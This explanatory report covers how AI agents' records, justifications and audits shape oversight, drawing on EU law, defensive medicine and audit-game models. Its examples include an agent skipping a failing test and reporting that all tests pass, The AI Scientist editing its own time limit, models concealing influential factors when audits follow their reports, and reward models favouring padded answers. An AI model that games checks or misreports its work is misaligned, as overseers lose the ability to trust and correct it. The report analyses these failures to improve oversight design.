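# Defensive documentation and reporting burden in the oversight of AI agents

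## What AI agents are asked to record, and what makes a record defensive

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as running commands on a computer or browsing the web. Nobody watches every step, so the people responsible for an agent usually want records, including logs of what it did, explanations of why, and reasoning they can read. Defensive documentation, an idea from medicine, is recording that serves to protect the writer from blame or a low score rather than to inform the reader. One question is whether demands for records lead AI agents to write more, to display compliance, or to fit their accounts to whoever judges them. Another is how much time and attention it takes to produce and read the records, which is called the reporting burden. Few researchers have tested either question directly on agents, and much of the evidence comes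 from mathematical models, experiments on parts of the problem, and human institutions with long experience of paperwork.

In this report, the overseer is whoever sets the reporting requirements or judges the agent. The overseer may be a person, a company, a regulator or another model. The reviewer is the human who reads the agent's record or answers its requests for approval.

### The records of one run

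For example, a company's billing program might print the wrong due date on invoices issued at the end of a month. An engineer describes the fault to a coding agent and asks the agent to fix it. The agent takes forty steps. It searches the code, opens some files, reproduces the error, rewrites a function and runs the program's automated tests, two of which fail. It fixes the cause of one failure, but at step 31 it marks the other test to be skipped. It then runs the tests again, gets no failures and stops.

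Meanwhile, the software around the agent has automatically recorded every command, its time and its output in a log. The agent does not write the log and, in a well-built system, cannot change it. Step 31 appears there as one edited line among thousands, and an engineer who searches the log later will find it.

The agent writes everything else. Its chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model produces before it answers or acts, and here it might include a remark that the failing test looks out of date. The engineer can follow this text on the screen, and another model may scan it for signs of trouble. The justification is the agent's account of what it did and why, here a page attached to the proposed change for the colleague who has to approve it. The agent also writes the engineer a three-line summary, which ends by stating that all tests pass, although this is true only of the tests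 that ran. A trace is everything a reviewer sees about a run: log entries, reasoning, summaries and screenshots.

These records differ mainly in who writes them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their own behaviour, with reasoning that did not reflect what drove their actions or reports that concealed failures. A log avoids that problem, but it shows that a test was skipped without showing why. It is also long. Mitchell and colleagues describe the material relevant to oversight as including the agent's reasoning, its plans, the tools it selects, the arguments it passes to them and its exchanges with other software modules. They describe this material as dense, fast and spread over components that can change or disappear. Even a simple question, such as why the agent chose a certain tool,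 can be impossible to answer in practice.

### What the records are for

One purpose of a record is to catch an error before it does harm. A reviewer who sees a mistaken step as it happens can stop the agent. Many agents also pause to ask permission before a consequential action, but people who answer many such requests tend to stop reading them closely, a decline known as approval fatigue.

Records are also used to reconstruct what an agent did. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. The scientists there run the agents under fixed conditions and go through the outputs, traces and logs afterwards instead of watching continuously. They have found runs in which an agent appeared to complete a task but had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. The paper also recounts a case that a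 person checking only the final result would have missed. The AI Scientist, a system for automating research from the company Sakana AI, met a time limit on its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend the limit when it should have made the experiments faster.

People also use records to assign responsibility. The billing company's log contains the agent's edit, the name of the colleague who approved it, and the minute he did so. If customers later receive wrong invoices, the record of his approval may matter more than anything the agent wrote. Passi and Singh warn that users of agents risk becoming "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for failures that others shaped. An approval record can protect the company that deployed the agent without making the approver any more likely to notice the fault.

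Finally, developers use records to train the next model. They can collect runs, grade them and adjust the model toward those with good grades. Mitchell and colleagues trace this use to the machine learning tradition of keeping a "human in the loop", in which people's feedback and corrections become training material. A record used this way affects the model's later behaviour, whereas an ordinary office file has no such effect on its author.

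### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these purposes into legal duties for "high-risk" systems. The category covers systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, recruitment and the administration of justice. It also covers AI in products, or in the safety components of products, that fall under the EU product laws listed in Annex I. It would normally include an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that fixes a billing program. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

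Under the European Commission's text of *Article 12*, a high-risk system must technically allow the automatic recording of events over its whole lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system once it is on the market, and to deployers' monitoring of its operation. The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. For other systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant.

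Article 19, in the 2024 text from the Council of the European Union, requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The duty covers only logs under the provider's control. Authorities can access them by making a reasoned request. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. It also requires deployers to monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer with reason to think the system presents a risk must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use.

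The European Commission's text of *Article 14* sets separate requirements for human oversight. A system must be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures in proportion to its risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

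None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Its recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements, which they say had made compliance more burdensome than expected. High-risk systems already on the market at those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The regulation also lists "Agentic AI" among the technology codes for the bodies that will assess conformity.

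The four articles require logs and capable overseers, but they do not require an agent to write a justification. A deployer that asks for a page of reasons with every action has chosen to do so, either to meet Article 14 or for its own purposes. The articles also do not address how much a person can read. Mitchell and colleagues criticize governance frameworks in general for listing what overseers must be able to do while barely addressing whether anyone can do it at each decision. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, add that the Act divides responsibility for mitigating automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers.

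### One record, several readers

A record that suits one purpose can be poor for another. An investigator wants the whole log because she does not know beforehand which line will matter. The colleague who must approve the billing change in ten minutes needs to know about step 31 and very little else. Passi and Singh describe the same problem for users. If people have to review every action, the agent loses much of its practical value, and if they see too little, oversight becomes nominal.

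Length is only part of the problem, because writers also change what they record depending on who will read it. Patients in England can now read their own notes online, and in *Patient Online Record Access in English Primary Care*, a survey of general practitioners, a dominant view was that doctors would have to limit what they wrote. One respondent usually added alternative diagnoses and possible further tests to help colleagues who might see the patient next. Since these could alarm a patient, the doctor expected to have to "deliberately decrease the quality of my consultation notes". *Impact of Patient Online Record Access on Documentation*, a review of research, treats such omissions as both a form of care for the patient and a danger, since the omitted hunches could help the next clinician. The doctors in this example leave information out to avoid alarming patients, not to hide mistakes.

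The conflict is sharper where someone could be blamed. *Ethical, Medicolegal, and Organisational Pressures Shape Patient Safety at Hospital Interfaces* (Nacu, Constantin and Rogozea, 2026) reports interviews with twelve nurses and physicians at a public hospital in Romania, each about a recent incident or near miss. Their notes served both to continue the patient's care and to allocate responsibility in case of later scrutiny. After a mix-up of labels, one nurse recorded an "identification nonconformity" and a repeated collection, but left out who had switched the labels. The next clinician can learn from this entry that there is a fresh sample, but the hospital learns almost nothing about how to prevent another mix-up. Of the twelve episodes, staff formally reported one and partly documented another; the other ten never entered the incident system. The study is small and covers only one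 hospital, so the proportions are weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows in detail how a true entry can leave out what an organisation most needs.

For agents, using records in training also conflicts with using them for supervision. Grading a model's reasoning or reports during training encourages text that earns good grades, so a reviewer who relies on that text to supervise the model is reading something shaped to satisfy the grader.

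### Defensive documentation in medicine

Lorenc, Khouja and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive healthcare practice*, define defensive medicine as a change in clinicians' practice that aims to reduce the likelihood of litigation or complaints. Their review covers 17 interview-based and similar studies from seven countries, and ten of the studies are about childbirth. Many clinicians said defensive practice was everywhere, but when asked for particular treatments, they named few apart from caesarean sections. They agreed much more about paperwork, and more documentation was the change they mentioned most often across the studies. "You write screeds and screeds to cover yourself", said a participant in a New Zealand study of midwives.

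Fear of a lawsuit was only part of the cause. Relatively few of the clinicians mentioned a lawsuit or complaint against them, and their worry was often vague. Guidance and performance targets also contributed. Danish general practitioners complained of "limitless, meaningless documentation" that government policy required for quality appraisal, and they singled out the long lists of things they had looked for and not found as defensive. A form and an appraiser can therefore lead a doctor to write such lists even if the doctor is not afraid of anyone.

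The review also shows how hard it is to call any single record defensive, because clinicians disagree about what counts as self-protection and what counts as proper caution. *Defensive Nursing Practices Among Nurses Working in Private Hospitals*, a survey from Türkiye, found that nurses frequently reported keeping more detailed records, but it concludes only that this may be related to defensive practice. Sometimes a note both protects the person who wrote it and helps the next reader. A doctor in *Applying clinical guidelines in general practice* described taking a patient off a blood-thinning drug because of a stomach ulcer, against the guidelines, and recording that he knew this raised the risk of a clot. He wrote the note to protect himself, but it also contained information the next doctor would want.

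A record is defensive, in the sense used here, only if it is written for protection and also fails to inform. Length is not a reliable sign, as the Romanian nurse's very short entry shows. An interview cannot settle an agent's motive, but a workable substitute is to look at what makes the text vary. Suppose an agent performs the same forty steps twice, and its justification is a page longer when a strict security officer will judge it. If the added page does not help the officer judge the change, it is defensive, whatever went on inside the model.

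### How an agent can come to write defensively

The pressure on an agent to write defensive records can come from rewards in training, instructions in the prompt, or a template that the deployer imposes. An agent has no licence to lose, and explaining its defensive records does not require assuming that it fears anything.

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then commonly adjust it with human feedback. In the standard version of this adjustment, the model writes two answers to the same request, and a person or another model marks the better one. The developers use many of these judgements to train a separate model, the reward model, to score any answer. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same request, the reward model puts the probability that a judge prefers A at 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give 50 percent, and a two-point lead for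 A gives about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the judges' choices as well as possible.

The reward model now replaces the judges. The main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, usually with a penalty that keeps the model from changing too much. The main model receives only the scores, not the judges' reasons. Any feature that the judges tended to favour can therefore raise the score and become more common in the model's writing, whether or not they cared about it. One example is length bias, a tendency to score longer answers higher when their quality is the same. Similarly, if the judges of coding agents cannot check forty steps and prefer justifications that list the risks considered and the precautions taken, the model will come to write such lists,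 even after runs in which it took no significant precautions.

The prompt works faster and leaves the model unchanged. A deployer may add a standing instruction to every task, telling the agent to explain each decision and demonstrate that it followed the security policy. An agent that follows instructions well will comply. In the billing example, it could write a paragraph on data protection for a change that touches no personal data, because the deployer asked for a demonstration without specifying when one was useful.

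When a record follows a template, the pressure to write defensively comes from the surrounding software. The company's system may refuse a code change until the fields "alternatives considered", "risks" and "tests performed" all contain text. An agent that considered no alternative still has to enter something, and the system accepts an invented alternative as readily as a real one. The result is performative compliance, in which the entry meets the requirement in form but not in substance. The Danish doctors' lists of negative findings have much the same origin. A more honest model would help only if the form accepted "none".

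An overseer cannot tell from the finished justification alone which of these pressures produced it, but he can learn something by removing them one at a time. If the padding disappears when he deletes the standing instruction or makes the field optional, the deployer can easily fix it. Padding that survives both changes probably comes from training, and the deployer can do little about that except ask the developer what the model's judges rewarded.

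## Mathematical models of reporting when only some claims can be checked

A reviewer who cannot check a whole trace must choose which claims to check. If the agent can predict that choice, or its training can adjust to it, the choice affects what the agent reports. Economists studied this problem for auditors and banks long before AI agents existed, and in 2026 several groups applied similar mathematics to language models. A mathematical model of this kind starts with assumptions about what each party knows, wants and can do, and derives the behaviour that best serves each party's goals. It can show that a rule rewards silence or padding, but experiments are needed to measure how strongly real agents respond.

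### Spot checks on a longer record

When a checker can verify only a fixed number of claims, passing the check is weaker evidence that a longer document is sound, even if the writer isn't being strategic. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) considers a checker who has time to verify only some of a document's claims. Suppose the document is equally likely to be sound or to contain exactly two false claims, and the checker picks b of its n claims at random. A flawed document passes if the sample misses both false claims, which happens with probability (n − b)(n − b − 1) / (n(n − 1)). With five checks on ten claims, a flawed document passes 22 percent of the time, so a document that passes is sound with probability 1 / (1 + 0.22), or 82 percent. With five checks on 80 claims, a flawed document passes 88 percent of the time, and a document that passes is sound with probability 53 percent, barely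 above the initial 50 percent.

To be at least 80 percent sure of a document that passes, the checker must verify 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80. To be 90 percent sure, it must verify 7 out of 10, or 53 out of 80. In the billing example, the agent's paragraph on data protection could be entirely true and still make a spot check less likely to reach the claim that all tests pass. This dilution should be weaker if the number of false claims grows with the number of true ones, because a random sample would then still tend to include false claims.

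Few reviewers would choose at random, though. Most would probably start with whatever the agent describes as important, which gives the agent some control over what they check.

### The verification game

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game between a language model and a verifier. The model answers a question and then states how much each part of the input influenced its answer. In the paper's example, a manager must choose between two job candidates. The input has five parts, or factors: the candidates' identity, their behaviour, the requirements of the job, their qualifications and the wording of the question. The model gives each factor j a number p_j between 0 (no influence) and 1 (decisive).

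The verifier can test these claims by replacing one factor, for example "White man" with "Asian woman", leaving the rest of the input alone and checking whether the answer changes. The true influence of a factor, Δ_j, is the probability that such a replacement changes the answer. The verifier estimates it as D_j, the share of n replacements that changed the answer. Each estimate takes several queries, so the verifier can audit only some of the factors, and the audit rule decides which ones.

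Each audited factor adds −(p_j − D_j)² to the score, so the best possible score is 0. On average, an audited factor costs

(p_j − Δ_j)² + Δ_j(1 − Δ_j)/n.

Here (p_j − Δ_j)² is the penalty for misreporting. The other term, Δ_j(1 − Δ_j)/n, is noise from the small number of replacements, and it remains even if the report is exactly right. If the verifier fixes the probability of each audit in advance, the language model cannot affect the noise, so it scores best by reporting every Δ_j honestly.

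It seems sensible, however, to spend a small budget on the factors that the language model calls important. Under proportional auditing with a budget of k audits, the verifier audits factor j with probability k·p_j / Σp, where Σp is the sum of all the numbers in the report. The expected score, or utility, becomes

U(p) = −Σ_j (k·p_j / Σp) × [(p_j − Δ_j)² + Δ_j(1 − Δ_j)/n].

An audit can lower a report's score but never raise it, and claiming that something is important makes an audit more likely. Even a true claim of importance therefore risks a penalty. An all-zero report is not audited and scores 0, which is the highest possible score.

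Suppose there are two factors, each with a true influence of 0.5, three replacements per audited factor and one audit in total. Three replacements can change the answer zero, one, two or three times, so the estimate is 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, and never 0.5. An honest report of 0.5 therefore always loses some score when audited, on average 0.25/3, or 0.083. Under proportional auditing, the honest report (0.5, 0.5) gives each factor an even chance of being audited and scores about −0.083, while the report (0, 0) scores 0. If the verifier instead audits each factor half the time regardless of the report, the honest report still scores about −0.083, but the all-zero report loses 0.5² + 0.083 on the audited factor and scores about −0.333.

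The incentive to hide comes from the noise. If both factors had an influence of exactly 1, every replacement would change the answer, so an honest report would lose nothing and would do as well as silence. In the job example, every influence is exactly 0 or 1. Zhang and colleagues state that a rational model would report only zeros there, but by their formula, reporting only zeros would do no better than reporting the truth.

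The result also depends partly on the convention that an all-zero report is never audited. A verifier who receives only zeros could instead audit a factor at random, which in the two-factor case removes the gain from hiding everything. Hiding one factor can still raise the score. If one factor has an influence of 0.5 and the other 0.9, the honest report scores −0.049. A report that hides the 0.5 factor scores −0.030, because the verifier then always audits the 0.9 factor, which is easier to estimate.

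### Bonuses and random checks

One possible remedy is to give a bonus, B, for each claimed factor that the verifier audits, but this encourages false claims as well as true ones. For a factor with no influence, the estimate is always 0, so a report of p_j earns B − p_j² at each audit, which is positive for any p_j between 0 and √B. With a bonus of 0.25, claiming an influence of 0.3 for an irrelevant factor earns 0.16 per audit. In the job example, the best response under the paper's bonus assigns about 0.39 each to identity and qualifications, although neither affects the answer. An overseer who rewards an agent for each risk it lists creates a similar incentive to pad the list.

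The remedy that Zhang and colleagues recommend is a floor of report-independent audits. The verifier spreads a share α of the budget evenly over all m factors, whatever the report contains, and allocates the rest in proportion to the claims:

audit probability of factor j = α·k/m + (1 − α)·k·p_j / Σp.

Hiding a factor then no longer removes it from scrutiny. In the two-factor case, the scores change as follows.

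| Share of audits independent of the report | Honest report | All-zero report |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (proportional auditing) | −0.083 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.083 | −0.033 |
| 25% | −0.083 | −0.083 |
| 100% | −0.083 | −0.333 |

A 10 percent floor is too small here because honesty is a better strategy than silence only above 25 percent. When both factors have an influence of 0.5, the threshold is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of replacements per factor, so ten replacements would lower it to about 9 percent. Making each check more careful can therefore partly substitute for making more random checks.

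To test realistic inputs, the researchers collected 4,000 answers from five language models to questions from four standard test sets, measured the influence of each factor, and computed which reports would maximise the expected score. Under proportional auditing, these optimal reports hid 36.9 percent of all factors by listing their influence as 0. The researchers count the other 63.1 percent as truthful, but these appear to be the factors that had no influence, for which 0 is the honest answer. With a bonus, the optimal reports inflated irrelevant factors, which also made up 63.1 percent of the total. If so, the optimal reports under plain proportional auditing hid every factor that mattered.

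When audits did not depend at all on what was reported, all of the optimiser's reports were truthful, and a 10 percent floor restored about 98 percent of them. The small floor probably works better here than in the two-factor case because most of the measured factors changed the answer either almost always or almost never, which leaves little noise. Two other standard scoring formulas gave the same pattern, so the problem is not specific to squared errors.

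A floor doesn't have to require more checking overall, since the verifier can draw it from the existing budget. For the billing company, it would mean checking some steps and claims at random, including ones the agent's justification doesn't mention. A reviewer who follows up only the risks the agent lists has no reason to open step 31.

### Tests on real language models

The ideal optimiser is a calculation, so Zhang and colleagues also gave the choice to the five language models, from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. They gave each model a question, a description of the audit rule and a menu of reports, including a truthful one, one with all zeros and one that inflated everything, and told it to maximise its expected reward. In the version where the menu showed the expected reward next to each report, the models overwhelmingly chose to hide the factors under proportional auditing and to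 tell the truth under report-independent auditing.

In the other version, the menu showed no rewards, and the language models had to work out the best choice from the description of the rule. They adapted to the rule much less and chose the truthful report much less often than when they could see the rewards. This happened even though they could read in the description of proportional auditing that the verifier would almost never audit a factor rated 0.

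The version with visible rewards mostly tests whether a language model told to maximise reward will choose a false report when that report is listed with the highest reward, and the models tested did. The other version is closer to practice, where agents have no table of rewards for their justifications. Its weaker result suggests that current models seldom work out such a strategy from a written policy. Neither version involved training, and training could teach a model to hide factors even if it never reasons about audits.

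The researchers also ran multi-round games in which the language models saw their past scores. Proportional auditing led to more hidden factors and less accurate reports, and the gap was clearer when the two strongest models played for 20 rounds. The researchers treat this as evidence only of the effect's direction.

Some reports were wrong without any such incentive. One question described an interview in which Helen did badly on the mathematics and John did well, and asked who was good at mathematics. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "John" and rated the importance of gender as 0, although swapping the genders changed its answer. In another case, removing any one of ten paragraphs changed a model's answer, but the model named only one paragraph in its report. Zhang and colleagues interpret that case as a failure of self-knowledge. A random check can expose a false account whether it comes from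 an incentive or from a model's ignorance of its own behaviour.

### When checks can follow the report

It can be right to check some kinds of report more than others. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) model people who apply for a benefit and may lie about their circumstances to get more. On average, a liar receives the claimed payment − (audit probability × penalty). An honest applicant keeps the whole payment, because audits in this model never wrongly find a lie. Suppose the honest claim pays 1, the false one pays 2 and the penalty is 4. Auditing the larger claims just over a quarter of the time makes lying pay less than honesty, and auditing the smaller ones would be a waste. The verifier in this model should concentrate on the claims that pay more, since audits don't harm honest applicants.

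*Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion for students who grade one another's work. A teaching assistant also grades some of the assignments, and a student earns a reward if the assistant checks the grade she gave and agrees with it. The researchers prove that the assistant has less work to do when the chance of a check may depend on the grade the student reports. The checks are noisy because the assistant can misjudge an assignment. But a student whose grade goes unchecked earns nothing, so she does not gain by avoiding a check, whereas in the verification game a check can only hurt.

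An agent that makes no checkable claims can also have acceptable proposals rejected. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) describes an experiment in which one copy of GPT-4.1 plays a trader who proposes deals and another plays a risk manager who decides whether to approve them. The risk manager approved at most about 9 percent of permissible borderline deals without checkable claims and more than 96 percent of those with them. The explanations averaged only 17 to 18 words. When the risk manager checked one of the four claims at random in each audit, 0.6 percent of the approved deals broke the rules, compared with 1.0 percent when it checked all four.

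Bańka and Chudziak attribute the low rate of violations to deterrence, but their own formula casts doubt on this. If a successful lie gains V and a detected one loses L, lying is worthwhile only while the chance of detection is below V/(V + L), ignoring differences in writing effort. This threshold is one third in their baseline and two thirds in the version with the strongest temptation. The risk manager audited only 30 percent of proposals, so lying should have been worthwhile in both, yet violations stayed below half a percent in that comparison. GPT-4.1 may not have looked for worthwhile lies. If so, the experiment is better evidence for short, checkable claims than for the deterrent effect of spot checks.

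### Whether training finds the best strategy

All these models identify the highest-scoring strategy, but a trained agent may not learn it. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) shows how a team of agents can stay silent even when it would score higher by reporting. Suppose four agents witness one unsafe task. If they all stay silent, the task goes ahead and the team gains 1 point. Random audits then deduct an average of 0.375 points from each silent agent, 1.5 in total, which leaves the team with −0.5. If all four report, the team scores 0.

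If only one of the four agents reports, however, the task stops and the team loses its point, while the fines fall by just 0.375, so the team is worse off. Training of this kind improves behaviour in small steps, so a team whose agents share the same learned behaviour and start out mostly silent moves back toward silence. In this example, this happens whenever each agent initially stays silent more than about 72 percent of the time.

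The researchers then trained small neural networks that had already learned to keep silent. When the agents shared one network and acted independently, they learned to report unsafe tasks reliably while still completing the legitimate ones in 0 of 48 runs. When they shared a network and all took the same action, they learned this in all 48 runs. When the witnesses of each task were in separate networks, they learned it in 9 of 48. These are simple one-step games with no language, but they show that an audit floor can make honesty the best policy without changing the behavior of an agent that has already learned to hide things. By the same logic, a rule that rewards hiding may not teach every agent to hide.

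### Crying wolf

The verification game penalizes claims and so leads to silence, whereas *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models a penalty for failing to report, which leads to a flood of reports. Banks must tell the authorities about suspicious transactions, and the authorities can fine a bank that fails to report one that turns out to be money laundering. In the model, heavier fines improve the information the government receives up to a point and then destroy it.

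The model involves one transaction, one bank and one government. The bank can pay to monitor the transaction, which gives it a signal that is usually right but never certain. It then decides whether to file a report, which cannot express how suspicious the bank is. The government sees only whether there is a report and decides how hard to investigate. The government fines the bank if it proves laundering in a transaction that the bank did not report, but never fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer.

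Suppose, for illustration, that one transaction in ten is laundering and that the signal is right nine times in ten. The chance of laundering is then 50 percent after a suspicious signal and 1.2 percent after an unsuspicious one. In the model, the government's optimal effort is proportional to the chance of laundering. For simplicity, let the government's chance of uncovering the truth equal the chance of laundering, and let monitoring and reporting each cost the bank $100.

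Without fines, the bank saves money by neither monitoring nor reporting. The government knows only that one in ten transactions involves laundering, so it investigates every transaction with a 10 percent chance of success and catches 10 percent of the laundering.

With a suitable fine, the bank monitors and reports only the suspicious transactions. The government now has a 50 percent chance of uncovering the truth about a transaction if the bank reports it and a 1.2 percent chance if it doesn't. It catches about 45 percent of the laundering. With these numbers, the fine has to be at least about $108,000.

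If the fine keeps rising, the bank eventually reports even the transactions that look innocent. When it doesn't report one of them, it pays the fine only if the transaction is laundering after all (a 1.2 percent chance) and the government finds out (also 1.2 percent), so its expected loss is the fine divided by about 6,700. A report costs $100, so reporting everything is cheaper once the fine exceeds about $672,000.

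If the bank reports every transaction, the government cannot tell from the reports which ones are suspicious. It goes back to checking one transaction in ten and catches 10 percent of the laundering, as it did without fines. Society is worse off than before because the bank still pays for monitoring and for reports that nobody can use. Takáts (2011), the journal version, summarizes the result as more reports meaning less information.

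Takáts suggests lower fines, a period free of fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report, which would make needless reports more expensive for the bank. In the example, a fee of $100 would double the cost of reporting and so double the largest useful fine. The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government then investigates harder, which makes not reporting riskier for the bank, so a smaller fine is enough to cause excessive reporting. The evidence from actual banks is mixed. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, found that inspections in Italy led banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones.

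An overseer creates the same incentive if he penalises an agent for every problem it failed to mention but never for a needless warning. The agent's best strategy is then to warn about everything, like the Danish doctors who listed negative findings. But two of the model's assumptions fit agents less well than banks. The model assumes that a bank must send the same signal for a trivial risk and a serious one, whereas an agent can rank its warnings or attach a probability to each. It also assumes that nobody can later reconstruct what the bank knew, but a log preserves much of what an agent saw, and a reviewer can use it to judge whether a warning had any basis.

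### A reviewer who tires

More reports can also fail because the reader wears out. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a coding agent whose actions first pass through a guard, a program that scores each one for risk. The guard lets actions with low scores go ahead and escalates the rest, which means that it asks a human reviewer to approve them. After ℓ escalations, the probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

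r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review, to 80 percent at the 35th and 50 percent at the 50th. From the 65th on, it stays at 20 percent.

Turan applied this formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting files. He chose many of them because they were hard to judge, and labelled 83 as dangerous enough to need approval or a block. A language model scored the cases that simple rules could not settle. A dangerous action gets through if the guard never escalates it or if the tired reviewer approves it. As the guard escalates more, it misses fewer dangerous actions, but the reviewer approves more of them by mistake.

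| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, escalating everything lets 57 percent of the dangerous actions through, while escalating 64 percent of all actions lets through 42 percent of the dangerous ones. A designer who ignored reviewer fatigue would conclude that the best policy is to escalate almost everything, because Turan's model penalizes missing the most dangerous actions 50 times as heavily as a false alarm.

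Turan chose the slope and minimum of the fatigue curve without measuring them. He calls the result a direct consequence of the assumed decline and leaves a study with real reviewers to future work. He also points out that real people make mistakes even when fresh, so the true error rates would be higher. The labels are uncertain too, because they are one person's judgements, and when a language model labelled the same actions in the roles of three different reviewers, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately.

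The result requires both reviewer fatigue and a guard that can, to some extent, tell risky actions from safe ones. If the guard chose actions at random, escalating everything would be best under the formula, because even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five. Holding some actions back helps only if they are mostly harmless. The result therefore supports improving selection as much as reducing the number of requests.

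Other curves are just as plausible. Turan took the idea of a reviewer whose performance depends on workload from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which models image classification shared between an AI system and a human expert. Its experts, also simulated, improve over the early cases and then decline along an S-shaped curve. In one example, accuracy starts at 90 percent, peaks at 100 and falls no lower than 70. An exhausted reviewer of that kind still catches most errors, so overloading him does much less damage than in Turan's model.

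### The assumptions that carry the results

In each of these models, checking capacity is limited and someone can use it up at no loss to themselves. The padded document uses up the checker's sample, the bank uses up the government's investigations, and the guard uses up the reviewer's attention. Adding reports or requests therefore does not reliably increase oversight, and past some point can reduce it.

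A strategic writer gains by leaving things out if only claims can be penalized, and by reporting everything if only omissions can. Overseers of agents often impose both pressures at once. For example, a template may require a list of risks while a reviewer questions only the risks on the list, so the writer's best response could be a long list of harmless ones. None of these papers models that combination.

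The assumption that silence carries no penalty matters most to the verification game. If an overseer rejects any action submitted without reasons, as the risk manager usually did, an agent cannot escape scrutiny by saying nothing, though it may still choose which reasons to give. The crying-wolf result depends instead on the assumptions that reports cannot express degrees of suspicion and that needless reports are not fined. Turan's numbers depend on reliability falling steeply to a very low minimum.

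The reports in the strategic models are also much simpler than an agent's justification. They consist of a few numbers, a grade or a yes-or-no signal, and the verifier usually has a dependable way to check them. To check why an agent skipped a test, a reviewer would have to rerun the task several times with one circumstance changed, and even then would learn what affects the agent's behaviour, not what it was reasoning about. The models also leave out style, although a fluent paragraph can reassure a reviewer without making any checkable claim.

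## Experiments on reward models that score answers by length

Length is a feature of style that is easy to measure, and a reward model's bias toward longer answers can affect an agent's writing even when the agent isn't being strategic. Most experiments on this bias use chat replies and solutions to math problems, so they provide only indirect evidence about agents' justifications.

### From a slight preference to a longer answer

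In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked answer length through each stage of training in three settings. In the first, people compared pairs of answers to open questions. In the second, Stack Exchange upvotes determined which of two answers to a technical question was better. In the third, a language model wrote both replies in each pair, with instructions designed to make one worse. The table gives lengths in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

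| Setting | Pairs in which the longer answer won | Correlation between reward and length | Average length before and after training | Share of reward gain left at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Technical questions | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| Conversations | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

The bias towards length starts in the preference data, where the longer answer won somewhat more than half the time, no doubt partly because longer answers often contain more. If a reward model could detect only which answer was longer, fitting it to the judgements on open questions would make it score the longer answer 0.23 points higher. That lead corresponds to a win rate of about 55.7%, since 1 / (1 + e^−0.23) is about 0.557.

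Among eight answers to the same open question, the correlation between the reward model's score and length averaged 0.72, where 1 would mean that scores rose exactly in line with length. Length would explain little of a good reward model's scores, because the model would also learn many other things about an answer. For most training pairs, the two answers' scores were close. In the few pairs with a wide gap, the longer answer usually scored higher, and the reward model's most confident mistakes were overwhelmingly cases where it wrongly favored the longer answer.

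Reinforcement learning then made the answers longer. Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training, and found that only 2 percent of the gain in reward remained for open questions. More of the gain remained for technical questions, perhaps because those answers started close to the length limit and could not grow much.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored content:

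reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L was a target length of 120 to 250 tokens, depending on the setting. Simulated judges, which were themselves language models, preferred the resulting answers to those of the untrained model 56, 59 and 64 percent of the time in the three settings. With the real reward model, the figures were 58, 58 and 63 percent. A reward for length alone had reproduced most of the apparent gain from training, and in two settings all of it.

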